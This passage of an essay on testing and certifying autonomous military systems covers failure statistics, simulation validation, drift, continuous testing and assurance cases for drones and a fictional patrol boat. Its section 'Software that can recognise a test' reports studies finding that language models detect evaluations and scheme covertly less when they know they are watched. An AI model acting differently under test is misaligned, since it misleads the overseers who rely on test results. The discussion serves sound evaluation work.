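Armed forces also face opponents who choose the conditions. If one combination in 30 billion makes the drone attack the wrong vehicle, random weather will almost never produce it, but an enemy who discovers it can produce it every day. The 3/*n* rule does not cover this case because it assumes that trials are drawn at random. Song and colleagues mention a civilian example, in which a man made Google Maps show a traffic jam by pulling 99 mobile phones along a street in a child's cart. Millions of ordinary journeys would probably not have revealed that weakness.

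For hostile conditions, testers have to assess how hard it would be for an enemy to find a way to make the system fail and then use it. A failure probability averaged over ordinary missions does not measure this difficulty.

### Checking a simulation against live trials

A simulator lets testers create snow, decoys and near-collisions without waiting for winter or destroying aircraft. According to the Department of Defense, methods that examine huge numbers of situations are less accurate because they rely on simplifying assumptions, while operational tests are accurate but expensive and few. The department's guidebook therefore recommends alternating between the two.

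Testers would begin with large batches of cheap simulated runs, perhaps of the drone's camera and recogniser alone. These show roughly where performance is good or poor and where it changes. The testers then fly a few live trials at the most informative points and compare the results with the simulation. If the two disagree, they find and repair the fault in the model, then repeat the simulated runs. If they agree, the testers include more of the drone's components or a wider range of conditions and start another round.

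The Department of Defense tells testers to compare the variability of simulated and live results as well as the mean, because results with the same mean can imply very different risks. Suppose the drone lands on average two metres beyond its mark in both simulated and live landings, but the standard deviation is half a metre in simulation and 1.5 metres in live landings. If the distances follow a normal distribution, the drone would land more than five metres beyond the mark about once in a billion landings based on the simulated results, but about once in 44 based on the live ones.

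A good match between simulated and live results applies only to the conditions in which the testers compared them. Testers use a simulator most for conditions that are too dangerous, costly or unusual for live trials, where they have the fewest live results to check it against. Twenty landings in light wind may confirm the model of the wheels and brakes, but they provide little evidence about ice on the wings or a new enemy jammer, even though the simulator produces equally precise numbers for those conditions.

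The recommended cycle can make this worse. To save money, the Department of Defense advises testers to skip expensive trials in conditions where the software will certainly fail or easily succeed. If the simulator renders snow poorly and wrongly predicts easy success in it, testers will leave snow out of the live trials and never discover the mistake. A sensible precaution would be to fly some live trials in conditions chosen at random from those the simulator rates as easy.

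Other errors come from the way the simulator runs. The Department of Defense prefers to put the drone's actual software into the simulated world, but software designed to make decisions in real time may behave differently when the simulator speeds it up. Running the simulator in real time removes that error, but also most of the advantage in how many tests it can run. The guidebook is inconsistent about how much simulation can achieve. It says in one place that simulation can address "all operational conditions and edge cases", but warns elsewhere that there are too many possible interactions to test the whole system comprehensively and that people may rely on simulation too much. The warnings are more convincing, since a simulator contains only the conditions that somebody has modelled.

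### Software that can recognise a test

Some advanced AI models can tell tests from real use, so they may behave differently in each. Joe Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), asked language models to sort records of tests from records of real use. The best model did much better than chance, though not as well as people. Bronson Schoen and colleagues, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), found evidence that models misbehave covertly less often because they are aware of being tested.

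A tester usually assumes that if the test conditions match the conditions of use, the behaviour will match too. With such a model, a militarily unimportant clue, such as a range's radio call sign or an unnaturally tidy scenario, could make behaviour in testing differ from behaviour in use. The experiments used general-purpose language models and do not show that any fielded weapon behaves this way. The concern applies to a system that uses such a model to plan its missions. The drone's vehicle recogniser may also do better on simulated pictures than on real ones, but not because it plans to behave well for testers.

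### What testers infer between the tested points

The arithmetic about combinations and rare failures also applies to ordinary software, which nobody tests exhaustively either. CSIAC (2025), a defence information centre, published slides about the department's companion guidebook for AI-enabled systems. The slides describe comprehensive testing as "no longer feasible" for many AI components, which misleadingly implies that it once was.

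Civil aviation strengthens the objection. In *A brief update on inevitable doubt*, Strigini (2025) recalled that in the 1980s Airbus claimed a 10⁻⁹ probability of catastrophic failure per flight for its computer-controlled aircraft, and Littlewood asked how the company could state a requirement as a fact. No test could have shown that the aircraft met that figure. Yet Strigini also noted that scheduled air transport has been remarkably safe. A defender of the existing method may ask why autonomous systems should need such impossible tests when regulators could accept those aircraft without them.

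Whether tests can cover the situations a system will meet depends on what testers can infer about conditions they have not tried. For a radar, they can infer a great deal from physics. The echo from a target weakens with the fourth power of distance, so it is about three times as strong at 30 kilometres as at 40. If the radar reliably detects a missile at 40 kilometres, engineers have good reason to expect it to detect the same missile at 30, provided nothing else has changed, without testing every distance in between.

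Testers can also interpolate without an exact formula if they know how quickly performance can change. Suppose the radar detects 95% of targets at 20 kilometres and 91% at 30, and engineers know that the probability cannot change by more than one percentage point per kilometre. The probability must then be at least 88% at every distance in between. It could fall to 88% at 27 kilometres, but if it fell any lower, it could not return to 91% by 30 kilometres.

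This rule often fails for ordinary software. The forgotten instruction in the wheel warning applied at exactly 111 metres, so tests at 110 and 112 would have missed it. Engineers have always used other methods besides interpolation to catch such faults. They can read the code, trace it to requirements and look for instructions that never ran during the tests. New airliners also resemble earlier ones with long service records, and they carry pilots who can intervene if something goes wrong.

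Engineers can't find a fault in learned software by reading its weights, and the Department of Defense notes that a learned component may have no physical model that consistently predicts its outputs. A recogniser may label a lorry correctly in bright sun and in deep shade but fail when a tree's shadow crosses the lorry's roof. Engineers can in principle calculate a limit on how fast a network's output changes as its input pixels change, but for a large network that limit is often too loose to be useful.

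This does not happen with all learned software. The collision-avoidance networks, for example, had only five inputs, so testers can place test points close together or prove what happens between them. Interpolating between test points is most doubtful when there are many inputs, the response changes abruptly and nobody knows which features the network uses. A drone that navigates by hand-written rules and recognises vehicles with a network may therefore need different tests for each part.

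### Searching for failures

If testers cannot assume that a system will work in conditions between those they have tested, they can search those conditions for failures. In *adversarial testing*, people or software play an enemy and try to make the system fail. Testers can also vary the simulated light, terrain and sensor noise at random and record what goes wrong. In *boundary testing*, a program looks for places where a small change in conditions causes a large change in performance.

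Boundary testing can save many runs. If the drone can land in light winds but not in strong ones, testers can find the limit among 1,000 possible wind speeds in ten runs by trying the middle speed, discarding the half that contains no boundary, and repeating. With 15 factors, the boundary is a complicated surface, so a search program fits an approximate model to the results so far and runs the next simulation where that model is most uncertain or predicts the sharpest change. The Department of Defense recommends such programs, including one developed for the Navy to test unmanned vehicles, partly to choose which conditions to test live.

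People can also look for failures by analysing plans instead of running tests. The Department of Defense describes a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas in which experts examined plans to fly an uncrewed aircraft under the control of a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the compulsory airworthiness and safety reviews. The experts used System-Theoretic Process Analysis, in which analysts start with the losses to avoid, map who or what controls each part of the system, and work out how each command could be dangerous if it were missing, unwanted, badly timed, or too long or short. They found 50 additional safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the flight test procedures. For example, some procedures for handing control between the human and the software were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to return control safely to a human might have been unsafe.

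This is good evidence that the compulsory reviews had missed important hazards. It doesn't show how likely any of the 50 was to cause an accident, or how many remained. The department cautions that the quality of such an analysis depends on the people who do it, and that the method does not itself produce probabilities.

Automated searches have the same limitation, although their output looks more like a failure rate. Suppose a program simulates 10,000 drone flights. It finds a dangerous mixture of crosswind and low sun, deliberately returns to it for half the runs, and records 400 crashes, all in that mixture. The drone crashed on 4% of all simulated flights and 8% of those with the mixture. If real missions meet the mixture once in 2,000 flights, it should cause about one crash in 25,000 flights, far below the 4% in simulation.

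Even that corrected figure leaves out dangerous conditions that the search never reached. A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, since the drone may be safe or the program may have looked in the wrong places. To make the correction, testers must know how often the mixture occurs in real missions. They can look up crosswind and low sun in weather records, but no records exist for a decoy that the enemy hasn't built yet.

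## Is the system that passed the system in use?

A test report describes one version of a system in one set of conditions. The radar's 16 detections, for example, were evidence of how that radar, with the software it had at the time, detected one kind of missile. If the radar, its software or the kind of missile changes after acceptance, the report is still accurate about the past but may no longer describe what soldiers have in the field. Premise 5 of the argument is that autonomous systems change in this way after acceptance, so the evidence describes an earlier system.

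### How the evidence goes out of date

Software updates are the most obvious reason the system in use can differ from the one that passed. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, John Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's first artificial intelligence centre, said the Air Force used to upgrade its command software in blocks every couple of years. That left time for developmental tests, operational tests and gradual fielding. He expected updates to artificial intelligence "in hours and days, not months and years".

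An update to a network can also change more than engineers intended. For example, retraining a recogniser on lorries under camouflage nets can make it worse at recognising buses. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of artificial intelligence, tells testers to consider even the effects of compressing a model to fit another computer.

Users may also give an unchanged system a new mission. In its guidebook, the Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed to destroy buildings and other static targets. When aircrews needed to hit moving vehicles, they worked out ways to do so with the same bomb. An unmanned surveillance aircraft that navigates by GPS has no crew to work out a new technique when a commander sends it somewhere the enemy jams GPS. The department also warns that commanders can make the opposite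 mistake and leave behind a system that would have worked in the new role.

The environment or the enemy can change while the software and the mission stay the same. Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a notice inviting research proposals, states that software that recognises underwater objects performs worse in coastal waters, where marine life clutters the images. A mine-hunting drone that passed its tests in open sea could therefore miss mines near a beach. An enemy can also cause it to miss mines by laying ones of a new shape.

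### A vehicle that avoids brown ground

The system may also change itself. In the Department of Defense's example, an autonomous ground vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches, and its learning software adapts by avoiding brown surfaces. The change may be barely noticeable, but testers would have to decide whether it was appropriate and how it would affect the vehicle on other brown terrain.

A much simplified version of such software shows how one bad experience can have a lasting effect. Suppose the vehicle starts with an estimate of 0.95 for the probability that brown ground is safe, and crosses brown ground only if the estimate is above 0.8. After each crossing, it moves the estimate a fifth of the way towards 1 if the crossing went well, or towards 0 if it got stuck. The branches reduce the estimate to 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. The vehicle now avoids brown ground, so it never makes the successful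 crossings that would correct the estimate.

A tester could easily miss this because the vehicle still reaches its destinations, by slightly longer routes, and its log shows no failures. The problem appears only when the sole route crosses a ploughed field and the vehicle stops at the edge. In the simplified version, the tester could at least read the number 0.76, but a real network would spread what it learned over thousands of weights.

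Learning can also cause *drift*, a gradual loss of performance. Suppose the vehicle recognises 95% of obstacles at first and loses 0.2 percentage points a week. If the tester checks it every Monday on 400 new pictures, chance alone will typically move her result by about one percentage point, so she is unlikely to notice the decline from one week to the next. After 25 weeks the vehicle recognises 90%. To see the decline, she would have to compare her results with the original score instead of the previous week's.

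A network that keeps learning after delivery can even suffer *catastrophic forgetting*, in which it eventually loses nearly everything it learned before, because it stores old and new lessons in the same weights. Rare situations are most at risk, since ordinary use gives the network no practice in them. Suppose 1% of the vehicle's missions are in snow. A year on dry roads raises its success rate there from 94% to 96% but lowers it in snow from 90% to 40%. Its overall success rate still rises, from 94.0% to 95.4%, so a tester who looked only at the average would report an improvement.

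Learning also multiplies the number of systems to test. After a year, a hundred vehicles that were identical on delivery will each have learned from different experiences.

Few fielded weapons seem to learn in this way. In September 2025, the Department of Defense described the difficulties of learning in use as "not yet widespread" and the capability as a long-term goal. This is an official judgement rather than a count, and secrecy could hide exceptions, but the rules for testing also suggest that such weapons are rare. The draft aviation standard covers only networks that stop learning before use, and the Department of Defense manual leaves out reinforcement learning until test procedures mature. This part of the argument therefore mainly concerns future systems. For weapons in service now, premise 5 mostly concerns frozen software that engineers replace from time to time.

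Freezing the software also has a drawback. The department's guidebook lists failing to use learning as a risk, because an enemy may exploit a system that always responds the same way.

### 78,000 trials a year

Suppose testers must show that each new version of a drone's software loses control on fewer than one flight in 1,000. By the 3/*n* rule, this takes about 3,000 flights without a loss of control. If engineers produce a version every two weeks, testers need 26 × 3,000 = 78,000 flights a year. A crew flying ten times a day would take 300 days to test one version, and engineers would produce 21 newer ones in that time. If the crew spent only two weeks on each version, 140 flights without a loss of control would show only that the rate was below about one in 47.

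Retesting is much cheaper when it needs no flights. A computer can run the drone's vehicle recogniser on 3,000 recorded pictures in minutes, so engineers can run *regression tests*, which repeat old tests after every change to check whether anything that used to work has stopped working. They can also compare versions directly. If the old and new recognisers differ on 40 of 10,000 pictures, and the new one is right on 30 of those and the old one on the other ten, the new version is better overall. But a person can check those 40 pictures in an hour, and may find that all ten new mistakes are pictures of ambulances.

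Reusing the same test pictures makes the scores less trustworthy. Suppose engineers train 20 versions that all have a true error rate of 5%, score them on the same 400 pictures and keep the best. If the versions' mistakes are unrelated, the winner will typically show an error rate of about 3% by luck alone. The Department of Defense manual therefore requires a separate set of test data that developers never see, which should become more comprehensive over time.

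Engineers can avoid some tests by analysing what a change could affect. If a programmer alters the format of the maintenance log and no flight software reads that log, the drone probably does not need 3,000 more flights. This analysis depends on tracing that engineers cannot do inside a learned component. After retraining the recogniser, they can tell which parts of the drone use its labels, but not which labels will change.

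They can also design the software so that fewer changes need thorough testing. The Department of Defense recommends *code isolation*, which separates safety-critical code, such as flight control, from everything else. Testers then examine critical changes thoroughly and other changes lightly. If 24 of the 26 versions each year change only noncritical code and need 100 flights each, the yearly total falls from 78,000 flights to 8,400. Isolation costs more at the start and works fully only if the whole design is modular.

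The US Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, drones intended to fly with crewed fighters, have some of this separation. One, the YFQ-42A, has taken off and landed using flight software separate from its mission software, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*. Another, the YFQ-44A, switched between two companies' mission software during one flight, as Shephard Media's *Anduril marks new milestones with YFQ-44A flight tests* reports.

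Isolation can stop a fault in the mission software from disabling the flight controls. But it does not help when the recogniser mistakes a bus for a military lorry, and neither does a monitor that checks only position, height and speed. The recogniser on an armed drone is therefore critical code, and engineers will often want to update it.

Testers can fly new software sooner if something else will catch its mistakes. The X-62A is a modified F-16 fighter that the Air Force uses to test autonomy software with a pilot on board. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the aircraft's safety trip system lets a team fly the software, update it with data from the flight and fly it again within hours. Edwards Air Force Base reports that teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights in less than a year.

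These figures show how quickly engineers can update the software, but not how rarely it fails. Even if the software had stayed the same, 21 flights without an accident would show only that the accident rate was below about one in seven. The pilots also intervened. Josh Wallin, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, said at Shanahan's talk that when the US defence research agency DARPA moved its dogfighting software from a simulator to a real aircraft, many of the novel manoeuvres that had excited its developers made the test pilots switch it off. An unmanned drone has no pilot aboard to do that.

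Finally, testers can reuse evidence from an earlier version if they believe that a change made no relevant difference. The benefit depends heavily on how sure they are. Suppose the old version loses control on one flight in 3,000. The engineers think there is a 10% chance that the update affects flight control, in which case they would expect a loss on one flight in 100. The overall risk on the next flight is

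0.9 × 1/3,000 + 0.1 × 1/100 = 0.0013,

or about one in 770. Most of that risk comes from the possibility that the update matters.

The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 shows how software that works in one system can fail in another. Its engineers reused navigation software that had worked well at Ariane 4's lower horizontal speeds. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster, and one number became too large for the space the program allowed. Both navigation computers shut down, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight.

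### Monitoring after acceptance

If testers cannot finish before a system enters service, they can continue afterwards. The Department of Defense uses the term *continuous testing* for combining the contractor's tests, the government's tests and checks on fielded systems into one process. For a drone, testers would collect its sensor data, software version, decisions and users' reports. They would also put fielded drones through realistic scenarios and have a "red team" try to make them fail.

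The Department of Defense manual requires a plan for spotting changes in a system or its environment that may call for more tests. The programme manager must also set criteria that will trigger more tests after the system is fielded. A new sensor, a new data source or a change in the threat could each be a reason to test again.

A trigger can also be statistical. Suppose operators check 200 of the drone's labels each week and normally correct 2% of them, or four. If the plan calls for new tests whenever they correct ten or more in a week, a drone whose error rate is still 2% will trigger tests unnecessarily in less than 1% of weeks. If the error rate rises to 6%, the drone will trigger tests in about three weeks out of four.

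This works only for mistakes that someone can see. Operators can correct the label when the drone labels a bush as a lorry, but a lorry that it misses may not appear in the record at all. Monitoring software can partly make up for this by checking the input, for example by raising an alarm when the pictures contain much more snow than the training data did. This check doesn't require correct answers to compare against, but it cannot show whether the snow is causing errors.

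When monitoring reveals a problem, somebody has to act. The manual tells testers to support automatic alerts, ways to disengage the system, and a return to an earlier version or a safer mode. An earlier version may not help if the enemy has new decoys. The manual's list of responsibilities does not assign anyone the larger decision of withdrawing approval from a whole fleet. The services have airworthiness officials who can ground an aircraft type, and a commander can usually stop using equipment she distrusts. But a commander who urgently needs a drone has a reason to overlook a warning. It would be safer to name the official and set the threshold for withdrawing approval before fielding, just as a written requirement sets the standard before a test.

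The department's guidebook acknowledges that contracts may not provide for testing after delivery, that current policy does not always support it, and that it may be optimistic to expect officials to combine development tests, operational tests and training efficiently.

### Retraining mine-hunting drones in six days

The US Navy's Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) is a documented example of frequent updates. It retrains the software that underwater drones use to find mines in sonar data. The Navy started the project in 2022 with the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces.

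The Navy tried the new arrangement at an exercise in autumn 2023. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that the arrangement cut the time to update a model by 97%, from six months to a few days. Domino Data Lab supplies the project's software platform. Its *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs* says that retraining time fell from 12 months to six days, and the time to get a model onto the drones fell from six months to six days. According to gCaptain, a Defense Innovation Unit official also said that the project had helped halve the time it takes to search the sea floor.

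The work became urgent in 2026, when the Navy was clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz. Reuters' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (2026) reported a new contract with Domino, worth up to $100 million, for software that could train drones in days to identify new types of mine.

These figures all measure time, so they do not show whether a model produced in six days misses fewer mines than the one it replaces. Retesting at this pace looks feasible for familiar mines, since engineers can test each new model on thousands of old sonar recordings. For a new type of mine, they may have very few. If the model recognises the mine in all of 30 recordings from separate dives, they can be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about one in ten. Faster computers will not improve that figure; the Navy would need more dives past the mine or a good copy of it.

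### Soldiers as testers

If an army fields software after a few days of testing, the first soldiers to use it will discover many of the remaining faults. An obvious objection to continuous testing is that it makes soldiers testers without giving them a tester's protections. On a test range, soldiers know that the equipment may fail, and they or the safety officer watching them can stop the trial. In battle, they may not know that the software changed that morning.

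The usual reply is that enemies adapt so quickly that there is little choice but to change systems already in use. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, told a congressional subcommittee in March 2024 that the GPS-guided Excalibur artillery shell hit its targets about 70% of the time when Ukrainian forces first used it. Six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming, it hit only 6% of the time. Patt estimated that a new weapon was at its most effective for only about two weeks before countermeasures appeared. Excalibur does not choose its own actions, so the example shows how fast countermeasures can develop but is not evidence about autonomy. Still, a drone that lost effectiveness as quickly and took six months to retest would be useless for most of that time.

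Ukraine has also made testing by users an official policy. In July 2025, its defence technology agency, Brave1, invited foreign companies to send new weapons, which Ukrainian forces would try at the front and report on. In a set of slides, DOT&E (2024), the Pentagon's operational test office, predicts that the side that can improve its software most rapidly and reliably will have the advantage in future wars. Shanahan suggested that in wartime, specially qualified soldiers might test updates in their own units instead of sending the updates back to a central facility. He also warned that competition with China could tempt the Pentagon to test too little.

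The reply is convincing when a failed update merely leaves a weapon as ineffective as before. Suppose jamming has reduced a type of drone to six hits per 100 flights, and an update has an even chance of restoring that to 60 and otherwise changes nothing. With the update, the army can expect an average of 33 hits per 100 flights, so it should not wait for 3,000 test flights before loading it.

The reply is much weaker if the same update might make the drone attack friendly vehicles or buses. A soldier qualified in the way Shanahan suggested could first run the new version on recordings of 300 different friendly and civilian vehicles, which would take minutes. If it made no mistakes, she could be 95% confident that it would mistake fewer than about 1% of such vehicles for targets in similar conditions. That error rate may still be too high, particularly for civilians, who have not agreed to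 take part in a trial.

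## Certification task by task, supported by an assurance case

If testers cannot show that a system will behave acceptably everywhere, an official can still approve it for named tasks in named conditions, then widen the approval as evidence grows. This is called *task-based certification*, and the Department of Defense recommends it in its 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems. The department also recommends the *assurance case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The two methods fit together because an official who certifies a task needs an explanation of why the evidence is sufficient, which an assurance case provides.

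### From requirements to tasks

A verification matrix records a separate verdict on each requirement. A boat that meets 195 of 200 requirements might be unable to finish a patrol because of the other five, or those five might make no difference to any patrol. In task-based certification, testers start with the patrol and break it into subtasks, such as leaving harbour and avoiding other vessels. They build realistic scenarios for each subtask, including threats and surprises, and choose measures such as accuracy, time taken and safety. They then run the scenarios, make adjustments and repeat. The official certifies only the tasks that the boat performs well enough. The department compares this to how human operators earn qualifications one at a time during training.

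Tate, Grier and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses had worked out much of the idea nine years earlier in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (2016), a study for the Air Force Research Laboratory. They concluded that traditional developmental and operational testing would not generally be enough to show that autonomous systems are safe and effective. They proposed that an authority instead license a particular system for specified missions, environments and ways of operating. One example is an unmanned aircraft that plans its own reconnaissance flights. Strong winds push it off its path and make it misjudge its speed, which is most dangerous near trees and power lines. Its first licence might cover light winds over flat ground. Later licences might add strong winds or obstacles, but not both at once, and a general licence would come last.

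Tate and colleagues wanted the authority to consider evidence beyond test scores, including mathematical proofs about the software, its record in similar conditions and even the developer's track record. To score behaviour, they proposed a *normative oracle*, which combines an answer key, a grader and a score. The answer key doesn't have to contain the right action. For example, choosing a good path across rough ground may be difficult, but it is easy to tell afterwards that the vehicle is stuck. This makes some behaviour testable even though nobody could have specified it in advance. It doesn't help with judgements such as whether an attack was proportionate, because military lawyers may still disagree after the event.

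The 2016 study is a proposal and did not license a real system. It acknowledges that it could not specify beforehand how to carry out every step or how hard the remaining work would be.

### Three certificates for a patrol boat

The table shows how a navy might certify a fictional uncrewed boat, 12 metres long and unarmed, that patrols a coast and reports what it sees. A supervisor ashore can stop it by radio.

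| Task | Main evidence | Limits | Grounds for withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight transit in open water | 20,000 simulated encounters with other vessels, and 300 live ones in which the boat always stayed at least 500 metres away | Visibility above 5 km, waves below 2 metres, no more than two vessels within 5 km | Any pass within 200 metres, two passes within 500 metres in 100 encounters, or any untested change to the navigation software |
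| Night transit in open water | 300 live encounters in darkness, including 60 with small unlit boats and 30 with tugs towing barges | As by day, plus a maximum of 10 knots and no passing between two vessels less than 1 km apart | As by day, plus a failed check of the thermal camera |
| Transit through one crowded harbour approach | A month of runs with a safety crew aboard, and simulations built from recorded harbour traffic | Maximum of 8 knots, with a supervisor watching continuously | Any collision, repeated need for the supervisor to step in, or a new ferry route |

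By the 3/*n* rule, 300 daylight encounters without a close pass give 95% confidence that the boat comes within 500 metres of another vessel in fewer than 1% of encounters. If it meets two vessels a day, that is at most about one close pass every 50 days. The navy might accept this, since a close pass is not a collision. But the same rate would allow up to one close pass every other day in a shipping lane where the boat met 50 vessels a day. The certificate therefore depends on the limit on traffic as much as on the trials.

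Some of this evidence also applies at night, because the hull, radar and route-planning software are the same. But the cameras' view is different, and the boat must use different clues. By day, it can see that a tug is towing a barge, but at night mariners recognise a tug with a tow partly by two or three white lights, one above the other. A boat that missed this pattern could steer between the tug and the barge and hit the cable. Thirty successful encounters with tows show only that the boat makes this mistake less than about one time in ten. The navy therefore forbids it to pass between any two vessels less than a kilometre apart, so that its safety no longer depends on recognising the lights. This rule will sometimes make the boat take an unnecessary detour.

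Certifying the boat for a crowded harbour requires a different kind of evidence. If the testers sort other vessels into six types, eight directions and five speeds, there are 240 kinds of encounter with a single vessel, and 300 live trials could cover them all. With three vessels at once there are about 2.3 million kinds, so 300 trials would cover at most one in 7,800. The boat also can't stay 500 metres from everything in a channel 300 metres wide, so the testers need a new definition of a safe pass. Until they have more evidence, much of the safety depends on the speed limit and the supervisor. If she needs ten seconds to notice a problem and stop the engine, the boat travels about 40 metres in that time at 8 knots, and more than 150 metres at 30 knots.

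If the navy counts every intervention against the boat when deciding whether to withdraw certification, a supervisor who wants to keep the boat in service has a reason to delay intervening. It would be better for someone else to review the recordings and count the times intervention was needed, whether or not she intervened.

A single fault may also lead to the withdrawal of more than one certificate. A broken thermal camera suspends only night work, but a fault in the route planner undermines all three certificates. Changing a requirement has similar effects, and Tate and colleagues warned that each change would require work to alter the system and further work to license it again. The navy therefore needs a record of which evidence supports which certificate.

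These limits also take away some of what the navy wanted from an autonomous boat. London and Danks argue in *Regulating Autonomous Systems* that such systems are meant, almost by definition, for situations that nobody can specify in advance, and that an autonomous car has to identify for itself what kind of situation it is in. If fog rolls in on a clear afternoon, the boat must notice that it has left its certified conditions and then act safely. The navy needs evidence that the boat can do both, even if it never intends to certify it for fog.

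### How far a test result generalises

A flying test covers only a small part of what a pilot may have to do, but examiners have good reason to rely on it, because people who can land in a moderate crosswind and recover from a stall can usually do many related things that the examiner did not test.

Suppose half the candidates are good and perform any manoeuvre correctly 98% of the time, while the other half are poor and do so 60% of the time. A good candidate has about an 82% chance of getting ten out of ten manoeuvres right, and a poor one has a 0.6% chance. A candidate who gets all ten right is therefore about 99% likely to be good, and has about a 98% chance of performing an *untested* manoeuvre correctly.

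Now suppose a machine's skills are unrelated, and its success rate on each manoeuvre is equally likely to be 98% or 60%. Seeing the machine perform ten different manoeuvres perfectly raises the examiner's estimates for those ten, but her best estimate for the eleventh is still 79%. Real machines fall between the two models. For example, two of the boat's tasks may share a route planner but rely on different sensors.

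Degroat (2015), in *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?*, reported a stronger view from Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle, transport researchers at the University of Michigan. They argued that graduated licences help young drivers because experience in easy conditions prepares them for harder ones, but that a self-driving car either has the hardware and software for a situation or lacks them, and driving elsewhere does not help. They still thought a provisional licence that excluded night and snow would make sense if the manufacturer chose those limits, and the car could take a wider test after an upgrade.

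This is right about frozen software, which does not improve with practice. But even if the boat learns nothing from daylight patrols, the navy can learn from them about the parts the boat also uses at night. Sivak and Schoettle's claim is probably too strong for a network that engineers retrain on mixed data, since pictures of ships in haze may improve its performance in rain, though someone would have to measure whether they do.

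Machines can also succeed for reasons that do not carry over to new situations. Ellis and colleagues describe a software agent that appears to have learned to reach a goal square on a grid but has actually learned to go to a green square. It will pass every test in which the goal is green. Tate (2019), in a later summary of the licensing work titled *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, argued that testers must examine a system's reasoning as well as its performance. If the system consistently acted for the right reasons, a licensing body could have confidence in it even in untested situations. This is a good answer in principle, but it requires testers to identify a network's reasons, which they can do only to a limited extent.

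A more practical check is whether success in one kind of test predicts success in another. In a companion volume, Tate and colleagues suggested measuring how "cohesive" a system's performance is. A boat that works in all winds up to 20 knots and fails above that is predictable, which makes it easier to license than a boat that fails 10% of the time for no discernible reason, even if the second boat's average is better. The navy could also compare earlier versions of the boat's software. Daylight results are some guide to night performance if the versions that did best by day also did best by night, but not if the scores are unrelated.

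Licensing authorities have had a long time to make such comparisons for people. The companion volume describes Maryland's rules, under which a new driver could not normally carry passengers under 18 from outside the family for the first 151 days, and an 18-month provisional period started again after an accident or traffic offence. It attributes these rules to long observation of many teenage drivers. A new type of boat has no comparable population, and even a hundred boats with identical software are, for this purpose, more like one candidate than a hundred.

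To get a driving licence, a person must meet a minimum age as well as pass a test. *A Driver Test for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), a blog post on safety engineering, points out that even a skilful 12-year-old cannot get one. The minimum age is a rough stand-in for judgement, which a short road test does not measure. The post suggests good engineering practice as the equivalent for a car. This is reasonable, although regulators have much more evidence about how drivers' accident rates change with age than about how a development process affects a machine's judgement.

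Machines are in some ways easier to examine than people. A navy can test one boat in thousands of simulated harbours, which would exhaust a human candidate, and repeat the whole exam after every update. Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026), in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems*, also propose that familiar routines such as driving exams may build trust better than technical checklists do. If so, officials should be careful, because a familiar exam could make people trust a boat more than its results justify.

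### An assurance case for night transit

An assurance case starts with a *claim*, such as "the boat is acceptably safe for night transit in open water, within the limits of its certificate". Engineers break the claim into smaller ones until they reach statements that evidence can support directly:

1. The boat detects other vessels early enough to avoid them.
2. It then chooses and follows a safe course.
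3. It recognises when it has left its certified conditions, and stops or returns safely.
4. The software and sensors on each boat match those that the testers examined.

The *evidence* for the first claim might be that the boat detected all 60 small unlit craft in the live trials, at an average distance of three kilometres. The *argument* is the reason this evidence supports the claim. In this case, the boat needs about a minute to confirm a detection and choose a course, and at 20 knots it covers about 620 metres in that time, which leaves more than two kilometres in which to turn. The Systems Engineering Research Center's *Validation Framework for Assuring Adaptive and Learning-Enabled Systems* recommends a method named after the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. The method makes the link between evidence and claim a separate statement, called a *warrant*, so that reviewers can accept the evidence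 but reject the warrant.

A *defeater* is a reason why the argument might fail. Suppose a reviewer notices that the range's safety staff had fitted metal radar reflectors to all 60 craft in the trials. The fishing boats on the real coast are wooden and often drift without lights. The navy repeats the trials without reflectors, and the boat now detects the craft at only one kilometre. At 20 knots, it would be about 380 metres away by the time it chose a course, which is inside the 500-metre limit. At 10 knots, it would still be about 690 metres away, with room to turn. The navy therefore adds the 10-knot limit to the certificate.

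In this example, every entry in the original test report was correct, and the boat had met its detection requirement. The defeater concerned the difference between the trial craft and the craft the boat would encounter.

The strength of the whole case is difficult to judge. If the navy is 95% sure of each of the four claims, the probability that all four are true lies between 80% and 95%, depending on how far its doubts overlap. If the doubts are independent, the probability is about 81%. But these calculations assume that the four claims are enough, so they can't show whether the engineers forgot a fifth, for instance that nobody can take over the boat by radio.

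The Department of Defense lists assessing overall confidence as a difficulty of the method. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017), by NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, reviewed proposals for calculating it. The paper showed that the techniques could produce implausible results and found little evidence that any would be trustworthy in practice. A list of the case's weakest steps is probably more informative to an official than a single confidence figure for the whole case.

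### AMLAS and Defence Standard 00-056

The claim that the boat detects other vessels depends partly on a neural network that interprets the thermal camera's pictures. For such components, the department's guidebook points to AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a process that researchers at the University of York published in 2021. It has six stages, and at each one engineers produce part of an argument about the component:

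1. They set the scope by stating which safety requirement of the whole boat the network helps to meet, and where the boat will operate.
2. They turn this into requirements for the network, such as finding 98% of craft over four metres long at one kilometre, including in haze and spray.
3. They collect data, and argue that it is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough for those requirements.
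4. They train the network and justify their choice of model.
5. They verify it on data that its developers did not use.
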